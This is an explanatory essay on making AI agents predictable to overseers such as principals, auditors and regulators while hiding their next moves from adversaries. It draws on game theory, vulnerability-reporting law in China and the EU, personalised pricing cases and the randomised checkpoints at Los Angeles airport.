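# Making AI Agents Predictable to Their Overseers but Not to Their Adversaries

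## What selective transparency is and why an agent may need it

Selective transparency means giving some parties the information they need to predict or verify an AI agent's behaviour while withholding it from others. The recipients are usually the person or company the agent works for, its developer, an auditor or a regulator. The information is withheld from parties who could use it against the agent, such as a rival bidder or a thief studying a security patrol. Both groups want to know what the agent will do, and information disclosed to one can reach the other.

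An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes agents that plan, use outside tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, and act with limited human oversight. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, whether it may hand work to other agents, or who pays if it does harm.

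### The parties and what they can see

Kolt takes his terms from the common law, where agency is a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. It is doubtful that software can consent, but "principal" is still a good enough word for the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. An overseer is any party entitled to anticipate or check the agent's behaviour, including the principal, the developer, the auditor and the regulator.

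A counterpart is any party the agent deals with on its principal's behalf, whether its interests are opposed, shared or mixed. An adversary is a party that gains at the principal's or the public's expense by predicting the agent. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents to protect their principals, includes a test that illustrates these roles. An agent replies to an outside party on a user's behalf. A second model plays the outside party, reads the reply, and lists any private information in it that would help in bargaining against the user. The outside party is a counterpart from the start, and it is also an adversary because it can use that information against the user.

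All these parties would like to know the agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. How much of the policy they can work out depends on their access. With black-box access, a party can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, it can inspect or analyze the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal computations.

An agent's policy can be a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors and picks each move with probability one third. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help an opponent, but one who can also predict the robot's random number generator wins every round.

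### Why an overseer wants to predict the agent

*Predictable AI* is a small research field that tries to anticipate where AI systems will work and where they will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the case for the field with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so the operator can use a simple formula to predict which trips are risky. Another's depend on fog. Two others fail in patterns that no simple formula captures. The operator can keep the first car off mountain roads and use it safely elsewhere, but has no such option with the last two.

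Controlling a system means being able to stop it, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour, and an overseer who cannot see trouble coming will often do these things too late. Predictability also matters for liability. Liability for damage usually requires that someone could have foreseen and avoided the risk, so if nobody could have anticipated an agent's behaviour, the injured party has a weak claim. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal who fails to take reasonable care in supervising an agent can be liable for negligent supervision, and supervision needs a design that lets the principal observe and understand what the agent is doing.

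The overseer does not need to foresee every action. People use AI systems partly to get results they could not have produced or predicted themselves. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a much weaker standard, "weak predictability", which an agent meets in a new situation if an observer can prove at least one decision it will not make. If that decision is the dangerous one, the proof may be enough for the overseer to give approval. Selective transparency depends on an overseer often needing less information to do its job than an adversary needs to plan an attack.

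Many overseers outside the developer currently get very little information. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agent products, which found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. This secrecy is unselective because it withholds information from auditors as well as everyone else.

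### Why the same knowledge helps an opponent

A seller who knows that a purchasing agent will accept any price up to $900 will ask for $900. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls information "a strategic asset", and self-interested parties have good reason to protect theirs.

A software agent is more exposed to prediction than a human negotiator, because an opponent who obtains its code can run a copy and see what it does before the real encounter. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. It proves that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulating player can benefit.

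In other games, the company deploying an agent gains when a counterpart can inspect it, so the agent should not be hidden from everyone. In the paper's main example, Alice considers handing $100,000 of savings to a company's AI assistant. Honest management would earn $50,000, split evenly, but the company could instead instruct the AI to take everything. If Alice cannot check the AI, she walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate it first, there is a stable outcome in which she checks five times out of six and the company cheats only 7% of the time. Compared with walking away, this leaves Alice $16,250 better off on average and the company $25,000 better off.

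Where interests do conflict, even a very small disclosure can matter. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studies attackers who alter images too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. The attackers have no access to the target model, so they practise on a stand-in. The defender chooses whether to use a model hardened against such attacks, and the attacker chooses whether to practise on a hardened one. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better on average when their choice matched the defender's. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, ordinary stand-ins cut the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49.20 percentage points more than the best hardened stand-in did. Against hardened targets, even the weakest hardened stand-in did better than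 ordinary ones, but by only 4.61 points. So learning only whether the target is hardened can help an attacker, though how much it helps depends heavily on the answer. The sizes of these effects will not carry over from image classifiers to bargaining agents, but the mechanism does not depend on images.

Outsiders can sometimes predict an agent's choices without any disclosure. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) tests how well a model can forecast an unfamiliar agent's choices from a few earlier interactions. In a small comparison on five bargaining agents, its main predictor's score rose from 0.672 with no earlier interactions to 0.881 with sixteen.

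An adversary that can predict an agent must still turn that prediction into an advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents built on language models information about what the other side valued. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, yet the informed side did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the real preferences did. A principal would be unwise to rely on this weakness in the tested agents for protection, because better training could remove it and a human opponent may not share it.

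### A guard with two sites

A small example quantifies the difference between knowing an agent's policy and knowing its next move. Each night, a guard agent can cover one of two sites, and an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible strikes one of them. A strike on an unguarded site does 2 units of damage at site A and 1 at site B. A strike on a guarded site does none.

| Loss to the principal | Attack on A | Attack on B |
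|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at B | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the guard covers A with probability *p* and B otherwise. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, so its expected cost is 2(1 − *p*). An attack on B succeeds when the guard is at A and costs *p* on average. An attacker who knows *p* picks whichever is larger. Raising *p* shrinks the first figure and increases the second, so the guard does best where the two are equal:

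2(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

The expected loss is then 2/3 at either site. Knowing the probability gives the attacker no better option than attacking blindly.

Hiding the probability would not improve on this guarantee. An attacker who strikes A one night in three and B the other two inflicts an average loss of 2/3 wherever the guard stands: 2/3 × 1 if the guard is at A, and 1/3 × 2 if it is at B. More generally, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) notes that in finite two-player zero-sum games, a player who announces a mixed strategy in advance does as well as one who moves at the same time as the opponent.

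An attacker who learns each night's choice before striking can always hit the unguarded site. On two nights in three, the guard is at A, so the attacker hits B and the loss is 1. On the other nights, the guard is at B, so the attacker hits A and the loss is 2. The average loss is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, twice what it was. The increase of 2/3 is the value of information of simulation, which Kovařík and colleagues (2023) define as what a player gains from knowing the opponent's actual choice rather than only the probabilities.

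A guard that always covers A does better than that, since the attacker hits B every night and the loss is 1. Randomising therefore helps only while the nightly draw stays secret. If every draw leaks, the randomising guard does worse than a predictable one, because on a third of nights it leaves A open to an attacker who knows it is open. If the draw leaks on only some nights, the loss is between 2/3 and 4/3.

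The principal can approve the two-thirds rule, and even publish it, without knowing where the guard will be tonight. But if the principal needs to know tonight's position, for example to send a repair crew, someone has to keep that information secret, because it would help an attacker as much as reading the guard's mind.

Security forces have used the same reasoning in practice. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a system at Los Angeles International Airport that randomises road checkpoints and dog patrols, and another that assigns US air marshals to flights. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) adds the US Coast Guard's patrols in Boston harbour, and observes that someone watching such patrols can work out how often they visit a target but not whether they will be there at a particular hour. Unlike in the two-site game, attackers and defenders in these deployed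 games do not value targets in exactly opposite ways, so announcing a strategy is not always equivalent to moving simultaneously.

### Structured transparency

Letting people use information without letting them misuse it is a much older problem than AI. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the goal structured transparency. A system has it to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a secret ballot publishes the count but hides each vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without revealing what else is inside. Selective transparency applies this goal to an agent whose opponents will try to get around the rules.

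Trask and colleagues break the problem into five functions and use the example of a letter to explain them. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues later applied the five functions to AI models in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. For an agent, the functions are roughly as follows.

| Function | In a letter | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | An auditor can run tests on the agent without reading its weights or its principal's private instructions. |
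| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive matter out of the text | Someone who reads the audit result cannot work back from it to the agent's policy. |
| Input verification | The signature | The auditor can confirm which version of the agent the test examined. |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the agreed test unaltered, and a user that the agent in service is the audited one. |
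| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | No party can widen access to the agent's records without the consent of those the rules name. |

The two kinds of privacy conflict with the two kinds of verification, since the easiest way to make someone believe a claim is to show them everything behind it. Trask and colleagues call one form of this conflict the bundling problem. For example, a driver's licence that proves the holder's age also reveals their address. The problem is far worse with an agent's weights, because an auditor who receives them to check a spending limit can also use them to simulate every negotiation the agent will enter. There is also a copy problem, because the owner of information loses control of it once someone else has a copy. Relying on a trusted inspector moves the risk to the inspector, who then knows enough to become an adversary.

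Credit scoring already involves this conflict. Lenders often keep their scoring algorithms secret on the ground that consumers would game them, but consumers then cannot tell whether the scores are fair. Trask and colleagues propose that outside auditors test the algorithm for fairness without anyone publishing it. OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a submission to a US government agency, argues more generally that auditors want answers about a system and do not need its raw data. OpenMined is a non-profit that promotes these tools, and its claim fits best when the auditor can state the question in advance, such as whether the guard covers site A on two nights in three. The claim is weaker for an open-ended search for misconduct, because the auditor does not yet know what to ask.

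The tools also work no matter who uses them. Trask and colleagues warn that an "ideal" flow of information always raises the question of whom it is ideal for. A developer could use the same arrangement to keep customers from learning how its agent exploits them.

Someone designing a selectively transparent agent first has to distinguish overseers from adversaries and decide what the overseers must be able to predict. Only then can the designer choose how to disclose it, whether by shared keys, privileged access, proofs or sealed hardware. If the agent keeps learning, the audit has to continue too. The designer also has to test how well overseers and adversaries can each predict the agent, and protect whatever the overseers have learned.

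## Deciding who is an overseer and who is an adversary

Job titles are a poor guide to who should be able to predict an agent. A regulator may share its files with an intelligence service that wants to break into the systems the regulator inspects, and a customer may have a better claim to an explanation than a business partner does. It is safer to ask the same four questions about every party:

1. What could it do with a prediction of the agent's behaviour?
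2. Would it gain by doing so at the expense of the principal or the public?
3. Who else could obtain what it holds, whether by law, by contract or by theft?
4. Could its role change while it still has the information?

The answers depend on the information as well as the party, so the designer has to ask the questions separately for each kind of information. For example, a shop can safely tell customers that its agent never uses ethnicity to set a price, but not the lowest price the agent will accept.

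The designer should give a prediction of the agent's behavior to parties that need it to approve, correct or stop the agent and cannot use it to gain at anyone's expense, and withhold it from parties that could only use it for such gain. Many parties fall in between, and for them the designer has to look for a smaller disclosure that is enough for oversight but of little use in an attack. If an adversary can obtain what an overseer holds, the designer should plan as if the adversary already has it.

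Harm to the public matters because a principal can cause it. If two shops' agents agree to keep prices high, both principals gain and shoppers pay more.

The table applies the questions to an agent that a retailer uses to set prices and bargain over large orders. One company trained the underlying model, and a second company, the deployer, runs the agent for the retailer.

| Party | Use of a prediction | Gain at others' expense | Who else could get it | How its role could change | Starting position |
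|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal (the retailer) | Set limits and stop bad deals | Yes, if it overcharges or colludes | Staff and contractors | It starts using the agent to break the law | Overseer, but others must oversee it |
| Developer | Find and fix faults | Yes, if it also serves rivals | Its cloud host and suppliers | It opens a shop of its own | Overseer of the model, with no need for reserve prices |
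| Deployer | Monitor the agent and shut it down | Yes, if it favours another client | Other clients, if it mixes their data | A rival buys it | Overseer of daily operation |
| Auditor | Check the retailer's claims | Yes, if it sells what it learns | Subcontractors | It takes work from a rival | Overseer, for the questions in the audit |
| Regulator | Enforce the law | Seldom directly | Courts and other agencies | A new law permits other uses | Overseer of legality |
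| Security agency | Warn of attacks or carry them out | Yes, if it exploits a flaw | Allied services and thieves | It moves from defence to offence | Both overseer and adversary |
| Rival firm | Undercut or outbid the retailer | Yes | Its advisers | It becomes a partner | Adversary |
| Customer | Compare, contest or time a purchase | Sometimes | Anyone who poses as a customer | It starts reselling | Counterpart with some claim to know |
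| Other AI agents | Cooperate or exploit | Depends on their principals | Their principals and developers | An update changes their behaviour | Counterparts, to deal with on conditions |

These classifications are defaults that the facts of a case can change. For example, an evaluator with commercial ties to the laboratory it evaluates is a less reliable overseer than the auditor in the table, and an employee of any overseer may misuse their access.

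### Reports that reach a second reader

The security agency is the hardest party to classify as an overseer or an adversary, because the same facts are useful for defence and attack. Governments already face this problem with software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into systems. A vulnerability report is a kind of prediction that a program will fail in a particular way when given a certain input. Both the vendor who patches the flaw and the attacker who exploits it need this information.

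Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies doing business in China to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. In *Sleight of hand*, written for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced who receives these reports. The ministry must share them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre, which gives its partner organisations access to them. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor with links to the hacking of Anthem, a US health insurer.

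In The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, Cary compared China's system to one in which US companies must report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency and the government then tells the CIA and the NSA to become that agency's partners. On its reporting form, the Chinese ministry asks exactly how to trigger the flaw and provides a place to upload working attack code.

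The evidence that state security can see the reports is stronger than the evidence that it uses them in attacks. Cary and Del Rosso document how the reports reach state security, but they infer their use in attacks, partly from precedent. According to The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, a separate database run by state security published flaws after 13 days on average but held serious ones back much longer, and Chinese hackers exploited at least one during the delay. Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws after the 2021 rules and called the rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

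Vendors may also have lost information. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry isn't passing reports on to vendors. CNCERT/CC now has to wait for a patch before it publishes a flaw, which could explain a delay, but the entries should have appeared eventually if vendors were learning of the flaws and fixing them. A foreign company that complied told Cary and Del Rosso it received no reports of flaws others had found in its products.

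The rules also have a defensive purpose. The Strategist cites a 2015 survey of more than two million websites by Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, which found flaws in 43.9% of them. The owners fixed only 4.7% after being told. The 2021 rules require vendors to fix the flaws they know about. Cary and Del Rosso accept that a shared database could help security companies detect attacks before a patch exists. A foreign vendor reporting to the ministry is therefore dealing with a real overseer that is also a channel to a likely adversary, a role the vendor would miss if it looked only at the ministry's own duties.

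### The European version and its critics

The EU now has a reporting duty too, under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the duty and its online platform started on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The notice goes to a national incident response team, which forwards it to the teams in other member states where the product is on sale. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally gets a copy at once.

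The biggest difference from China is that manufacturers must report a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that someone is exploiting it without permission (Mondaq, *Ready, respond, report*). A European report therefore usually concerns a flaw that at least one attacker already knows about, whereas the Chinese state may learn of a flaw before anyone else outside the company that found it.

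Critics objected that every other attacker would still learn something new. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), written by security experts about the draft law, warned that dozens of agencies would hold an up-to-date list of unpatched products. Attackers would want to steal the list, and knowing that a flaw exists can be enough for a skilled person to find it. Researchers might stop reporting flaws to manufacturers if each report triggered many government notices. The letter asked the EU to forbid agencies to use the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and to require reports only after a fix was public. INCYBER's *Vulnerability reporting in the Cyber Resilience Act* compared the draft with the Chinese system.

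Some of the later rules respond to the fear of leaks. Article 16 of the act, in the text on EUR-Lex, calls for sharing information about flaws that have no remedy yet only with those who need to know. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) lets the first team delay forwarding a report when the details would be enough to build an attack and handling restrictions would not contain the risk. The team may also withhold a report from a particular country's team if a security breach or weak defences there cast doubt on whether that team can keep the information secret. The regulation therefore lets the first team consider who else could obtain the information and decide separately for each recipient.

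Less has been done to address the fear of official misuse. Article 16 does not ban using a report for intelligence purposes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition HPC Comment on EU CRA Delegated Act* summarises two industry groups' objections to the Commission's draft rules. Both groups noted that most member states have no law or formal policy on how their governments may use vulnerability data. They also feared diplomatic friction, because one country's team has to judge whether another's is competent.

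A duty to report ways of manipulating AI agents would raise the same issues. Suppose a developer finds a phrase that makes a bargaining agent reveal its lowest price, and reports it to a government body. That body could warn other users, but a trade ministry in the same government could use the phrase in a negotiation. The EU's narrow trigger would limit the number of reports, and its right to withhold them would limit who sees them. Neither would stop a recipient from exploiting a report, so whoever designs the duty would also want the ban that the critics requested.

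### Counterparts that should see more

Some counterparts should see more of an agent than ordinary outsiders do, because they would otherwise know too little about it to agree to a deal that both sides want. Alice, in the earlier example, would not trust an AI assistant with her savings until she could simulate it. When both sides use software agents, each side can inspect the other's agent.

Tennenholtz studied this possibility in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, each player might earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Without access to each other's code, both defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. With access, both can submit this program: "If the other program's text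 is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." Both then cooperate and earn 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that such equilibria can sustain any pair of payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.

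Comparing text is fragile because one extra space is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces the comparison with simulation. With a small probability, such as 5%, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates because of the 5% rule, and every level above copies it. So both programs cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them in different languages. Against a program that always defects, this one cooperates only 5% of the time. The defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

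These results assume that the code each side reads is the code that will run, that nobody can change it afterwards, and that no human overrides its choice. The basic model also assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. An agent built on a language model fits these assumptions poorly because its behaviour depends on billions of weights, its instructions and whatever its tools return. Reading everything that determines its behaviour is difficult, and a simulation may not match the real encounter.

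Mutual transparency can also hurt people outside the deal. If the two players are competing retailers, "cooperate" may mean keeping prices high, and the same programs then enforce a cartel. A regulator should therefore be able to see what pricing agents disclose to each other, even when both principals are happy with the exchange.

Reading an agent's whole program may also reveal private information, such as its principal's costs. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) by letting an agent release private information only to counterparts that make a suitable commitment in return.

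For example, suppose a supplier can make a part for $60. A manufacturer values the part at $100 if the supplier's factory is reliable and at nothing if it isn't, and half of all factories are unreliable. Without proof, the manufacturer will pay no more than $50, so a reliable supplier won't sell. Its production records would prove its reliability, but they also describe its method, which the manufacturer could copy instead of buying the part. A supplier that fears this keeps the records closed, and the two miss a joint gain of $40. With conditional disclosure, the supplier's agent opens the records only if the manufacturer's agent has committed not to copy the method and to pay $80 for a part from a reliable factory, a price at which each side gains $20.

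If the records revealed nothing except reliability, the supplier could publish them, and buyers would infer that suppliers who didn't were less reliable. The condition is useful because the records that prove reliability also reveal something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain assumptions, such arrangements can produce outcomes that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, even once all the private facts are known.

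Their result holds only if the recipient can verify the information and the commitments are binding. In practice, the commitment also has to cover every later use of the information. Otherwise, the manufacturer's agent could keep its promise and an engineer who saw the records could still copy the method next year. The theory also does not determine which commitment to ask for. A price of $65 would also leave both sides better off, so two agents that insist on different prices can still fail to trade.

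### The shopper and the pricing agent

A shopper who can predict a retailer's pricing agent will pay less, and the retailer loses what the shopper saves. A literal reading of the definition therefore makes every bargain hunter an adversary. Consumer advocates would answer that the shopper is owed an explanation of the price. The disagreement is about whether the retailer has a fair claim to that money.

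The retailer's best argument for secrecy is that it can help poorer shoppers. Suppose an item costs the retailer $40. Half of its shoppers would pay up to $100 and half up to $60. The agent charges $100 but lowers the price to $55 for people who leave the item in their basket for two days, which only the second group does. Everyone buys, and the average profit per shopper is $37.50. If the agent explains its rule, everyone waits, and the profit falls to $15. The retailer would do better to charge everyone $100, sell to half of them and make $30 per shopper, but then the people who needed the discount would go without. An explanation would also reach competitors, since anyone can pose as a customer, and shoppers' own AI agents could exploit the rule thousands of times a day.

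The shopper's case for knowing the pricing rule is strongest when, for example, the agent infers from a search history that a parent urgently needs medicine for a child, and raises the price. If the parent learned this and bought elsewhere, the retailer would lose only the money it was making from the parent's distress. The inference may also be wrong, and nobody can correct a mistake they don't know about. The retailer already uses the shopper's data to predict the shopper, so keeping the rule secret preserves an advantage that only the retailer has. An auditor could check thousands of sales for unlawful discrimination, but would be unlikely to notice one parent's case.

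The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives shoppers part of what they want by requiring online sellers to tell them when a price has been personalised by automated means, though not how. The EU's Court of Justice went further on credit checks in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment, and the court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used the customer's data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The right to an explanation covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which may not include an ordinary shop price.

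The shopper has the stronger claim to an explanation when it concerns personal facts that the agent may have got wrong or should not have used. The retailer has the stronger claim to secrecy about its reserve price and about rules that anyone could easily exploit. Sometimes the personal facts reveal the whole rule, as when a shopper learns that waiting two days earned the discount. The retailer could avoid this conflict by tying the discount to something hard to fake, such as proof of student status, and then explaining the rule to everyone.

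## Choosing what must be predictable: properties or actions

A bank that approves a trading agent needs to know that the agent will never risk more than a fixed sum, but it doesn't need to know which shares the agent will buy tomorrow. Rival traders would pay well for that information. The designer has to decide what each overseer must be able to predict, because different tasks call for different predictions, and some predictions are much safer to share than others.

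### Three levels of prediction

Let *h* be a history, meaning everything an agent has observed and done up to some moment. For each history, the agent's policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *h*) that it takes action *a* next. Someone can predict the agent at three levels:

- Property: they know that every history the agent can produce, whatever anyone else does, belongs to a permitted set *P*. "The agent never pays more than $100" is a property.
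- Distribution: they know π(*a* | *h*), the probability of each action.
- Action: they know which action comes next.

An overseer can disprove a claimed property with a single history that falls outside *P*. A claimed probability is harder to check. A guard that covers a site each night with probability 2/3 will cover it ten nights in a row about 1.7% of the time, so a run like that is suspicious but doesn't prove that the guard has broken its rule.

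An amateur playing a strong chess program can be almost sure that it will win, even though she can't predict its next move. If she always could, she could play just as well herself. Her confidence rests on the program's record against players better than her. Since the program could still lose, winning is a property only in a looser sense: the game's history belongs to *P*, the set of games the program wins, with, say, 99.9% probability. "The program never makes an illegal move" can be a property in the strict sense, and she could confirm it by reading the code that generates the moves. An overseer should ask whether a claim is supported by a track record or by the code, because a record against ordinary opponents may not hold against one who is looking for weaknesses.

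Knowing the program's moves in advance would help the amateur win, but expecting to lose doesn't. If the program always plays the same reply in the same position, anyone who beats it once can win again by replaying the game.

To license an agent, a regulator mostly needs to predict the agent's properties. Licensing happens before the agent has met most of the situations it will face, so the regulator cannot ask for a list of actions. Sometimes the regulator also needs to predict the distribution of the agent's actions, for example to confirm that a tax agency's agent audits rich and poor districts at the same rate.

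Liability depends partly on whether the developer could have foreseen a harm, which is a question about the agent's properties. A court also asks what the agent did, and it can learn this from a log even if no one predicted the action.

Live intervention requires knowing the specific action in advance. A supervisor who can veto a payment has to see it before it goes out, but only that payment, and only for long enough to decide. Advance knowledge of specific actions is therefore the information most useful to an adversary, but few overseers need it, and those who do need it only briefly.

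### Publishing the probabilities and hiding the draw

The two-site guard lost nothing by publishing its probabilities, and neither does any other agent in a zero-sum game, as long as its probabilities are the right ones. Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the agent's payoff when it plays *s* and its opponent plays *t*. An agent that announces a mixed strategy σ should expect the opponent to choose whichever *t* is worst for it, so it picks the σ that makes this worst case as good as possible. An agent that keeps σ secret still faces an opponent who can choose a mixed strategy τ to limit what the agent can earn. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the two calculations give the same number:

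max over σ of min over *t* of *u*(σ, *t*) = min over τ of max over *s* of *u*(*s*, τ)

The left side is what the agent can guarantee itself after announcing its strategy, and the right side is the most it can guarantee itself if it keeps quiet. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the best mixed strategy to announce in such a game is also the best cautious strategy when the players move simultaneously.

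Publishing any other strategy can give an opponent an advantage. Suppose a robot playing rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who knows this plays paper every round, wins half the rounds, loses a quarter, and gains 25 cents a round on average.

A robot that picks each move a third of the time is safe from this, but it can't exploit a weak opponent. If a child always plays rock, a robot that adapts to its opponents could win every round with paper until the child noticed. Such a robot has no fixed probabilities to publish, although its developer might disclose the learning rule instead.

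### Commitment when interests partly overlap

Most dealings between agents are not zero-sum, and in these an agent can do better by publishing its policy than by keeping it secret. Conitzer gives a small game whose payoffs could describe a supplier's agent and a buyer. The supplier does cheap or careful work, while the buyer places a small or large order. Each cell lists the supplier's payoff first.

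| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap work | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Careful work | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the buyer and supplier choose at the same time, the supplier does cheap work, because that earns it 1 more whatever the buyer does. The buyer expects this and places a small order, so each gets 1. If the supplier can commit to careful work and show the buyer that commitment, the buyer places a large order and the supplier gets 2.

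The supplier can do even better by committing to careful work 51% of the time. A large order then earns the buyer 0.51 on average and a small one 0.49, so the buyer still places the large order, and the supplier averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. The buyer gets about half what it would have had without any commitment, so a counterpart may have reason to dislike a policy that the agent's principal is happy to publish.

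The draw has to stay hidden here too. If the buyer could see before ordering whether the work would be careful, it would place large orders only for careful work. The supplier's average payoff would then fall to 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 1.51, less than it would get by always being careful.

A method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 finds the supplier's best commitment in two steps. First, for each reply the buyer could make, it finds the supplier's best strategy among those that make this reply the buyer's best one. Then it picks the strategy with the highest payoff for the supplier. To get a large order, the supplier must be careful at least half the time, and it earns the most, 2.5, by being careful exactly half the time. To get a small order, it does best with cheap work and earns 1. So it commits to being careful half the time, and 2.5 is its Stackelberg value, the payoff it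 can secure by committing first when the other side responds optimally.

At exactly half, though, the buyer has no reason to prefer either order. The standard solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that such ties are broken in favour of the leader, the side that commits first (*Pure or Unstable* (2026) defines it). If the buyer broke the tie the other way, the supplier would get only 0.5. Promising 51% instead of 50% removes this risk and lowers the supplier's payoff by only 0.01.

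The advantage is general. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that in two-player games with finitely many actions, the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those it could get when both sides move at once. But the commitment must be binding and visible to the follower. A supplier that merely promises careful work would gain 1 by breaking the promise, so a sensible buyer would ignore it. The leader must also know the follower's payoffs well enough to predict its reply.

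*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) strengthens the case for keeping the draw secret. It shows that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, if a leader's best commitment is a single fixed action, that action and the follower's reply form an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The supplier's game shows why. Always doing careful work was not an equilibrium, so the supplier could mix in some cheap work and earn more before the buyer changed its order. A leader who gains more from commitment than any simultaneous equilibrium would give it must therefore be randomising, so it has a draw to keep secret.

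### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In the mid-2000s, police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers and dog teams to cover its six inbound roads and eight terminals, as the computer scientist Milind Tambe explained in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that the police used to run one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order. Anyone who recorded the locations could work out where the next checkpoint would be.

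In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR, a program that Tambe's group built to randomise the checkpoints, and in November they extended it to dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how it works. For each time slot, the program lists every way of placing the available checkpoints. It then assigns payoffs to the police and to several types of attacker for each combination of placement and target road. The payoffs depend on the attacker's abilities, the damage an attack by that road could do, and the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. From these payoffs the program computes the best mixed strategy for the police, assuming that every attacker knows the probabilities but not the day's draw. It then draws a placement at random using those probabilities and shows it to the police.

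In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three places. A and B are valuable, and C is much less so. The program might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. An attacker who learned these odds would know that C is usually unguarded, but an attack matters least there. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker may welcome publicity even if the police catch him.

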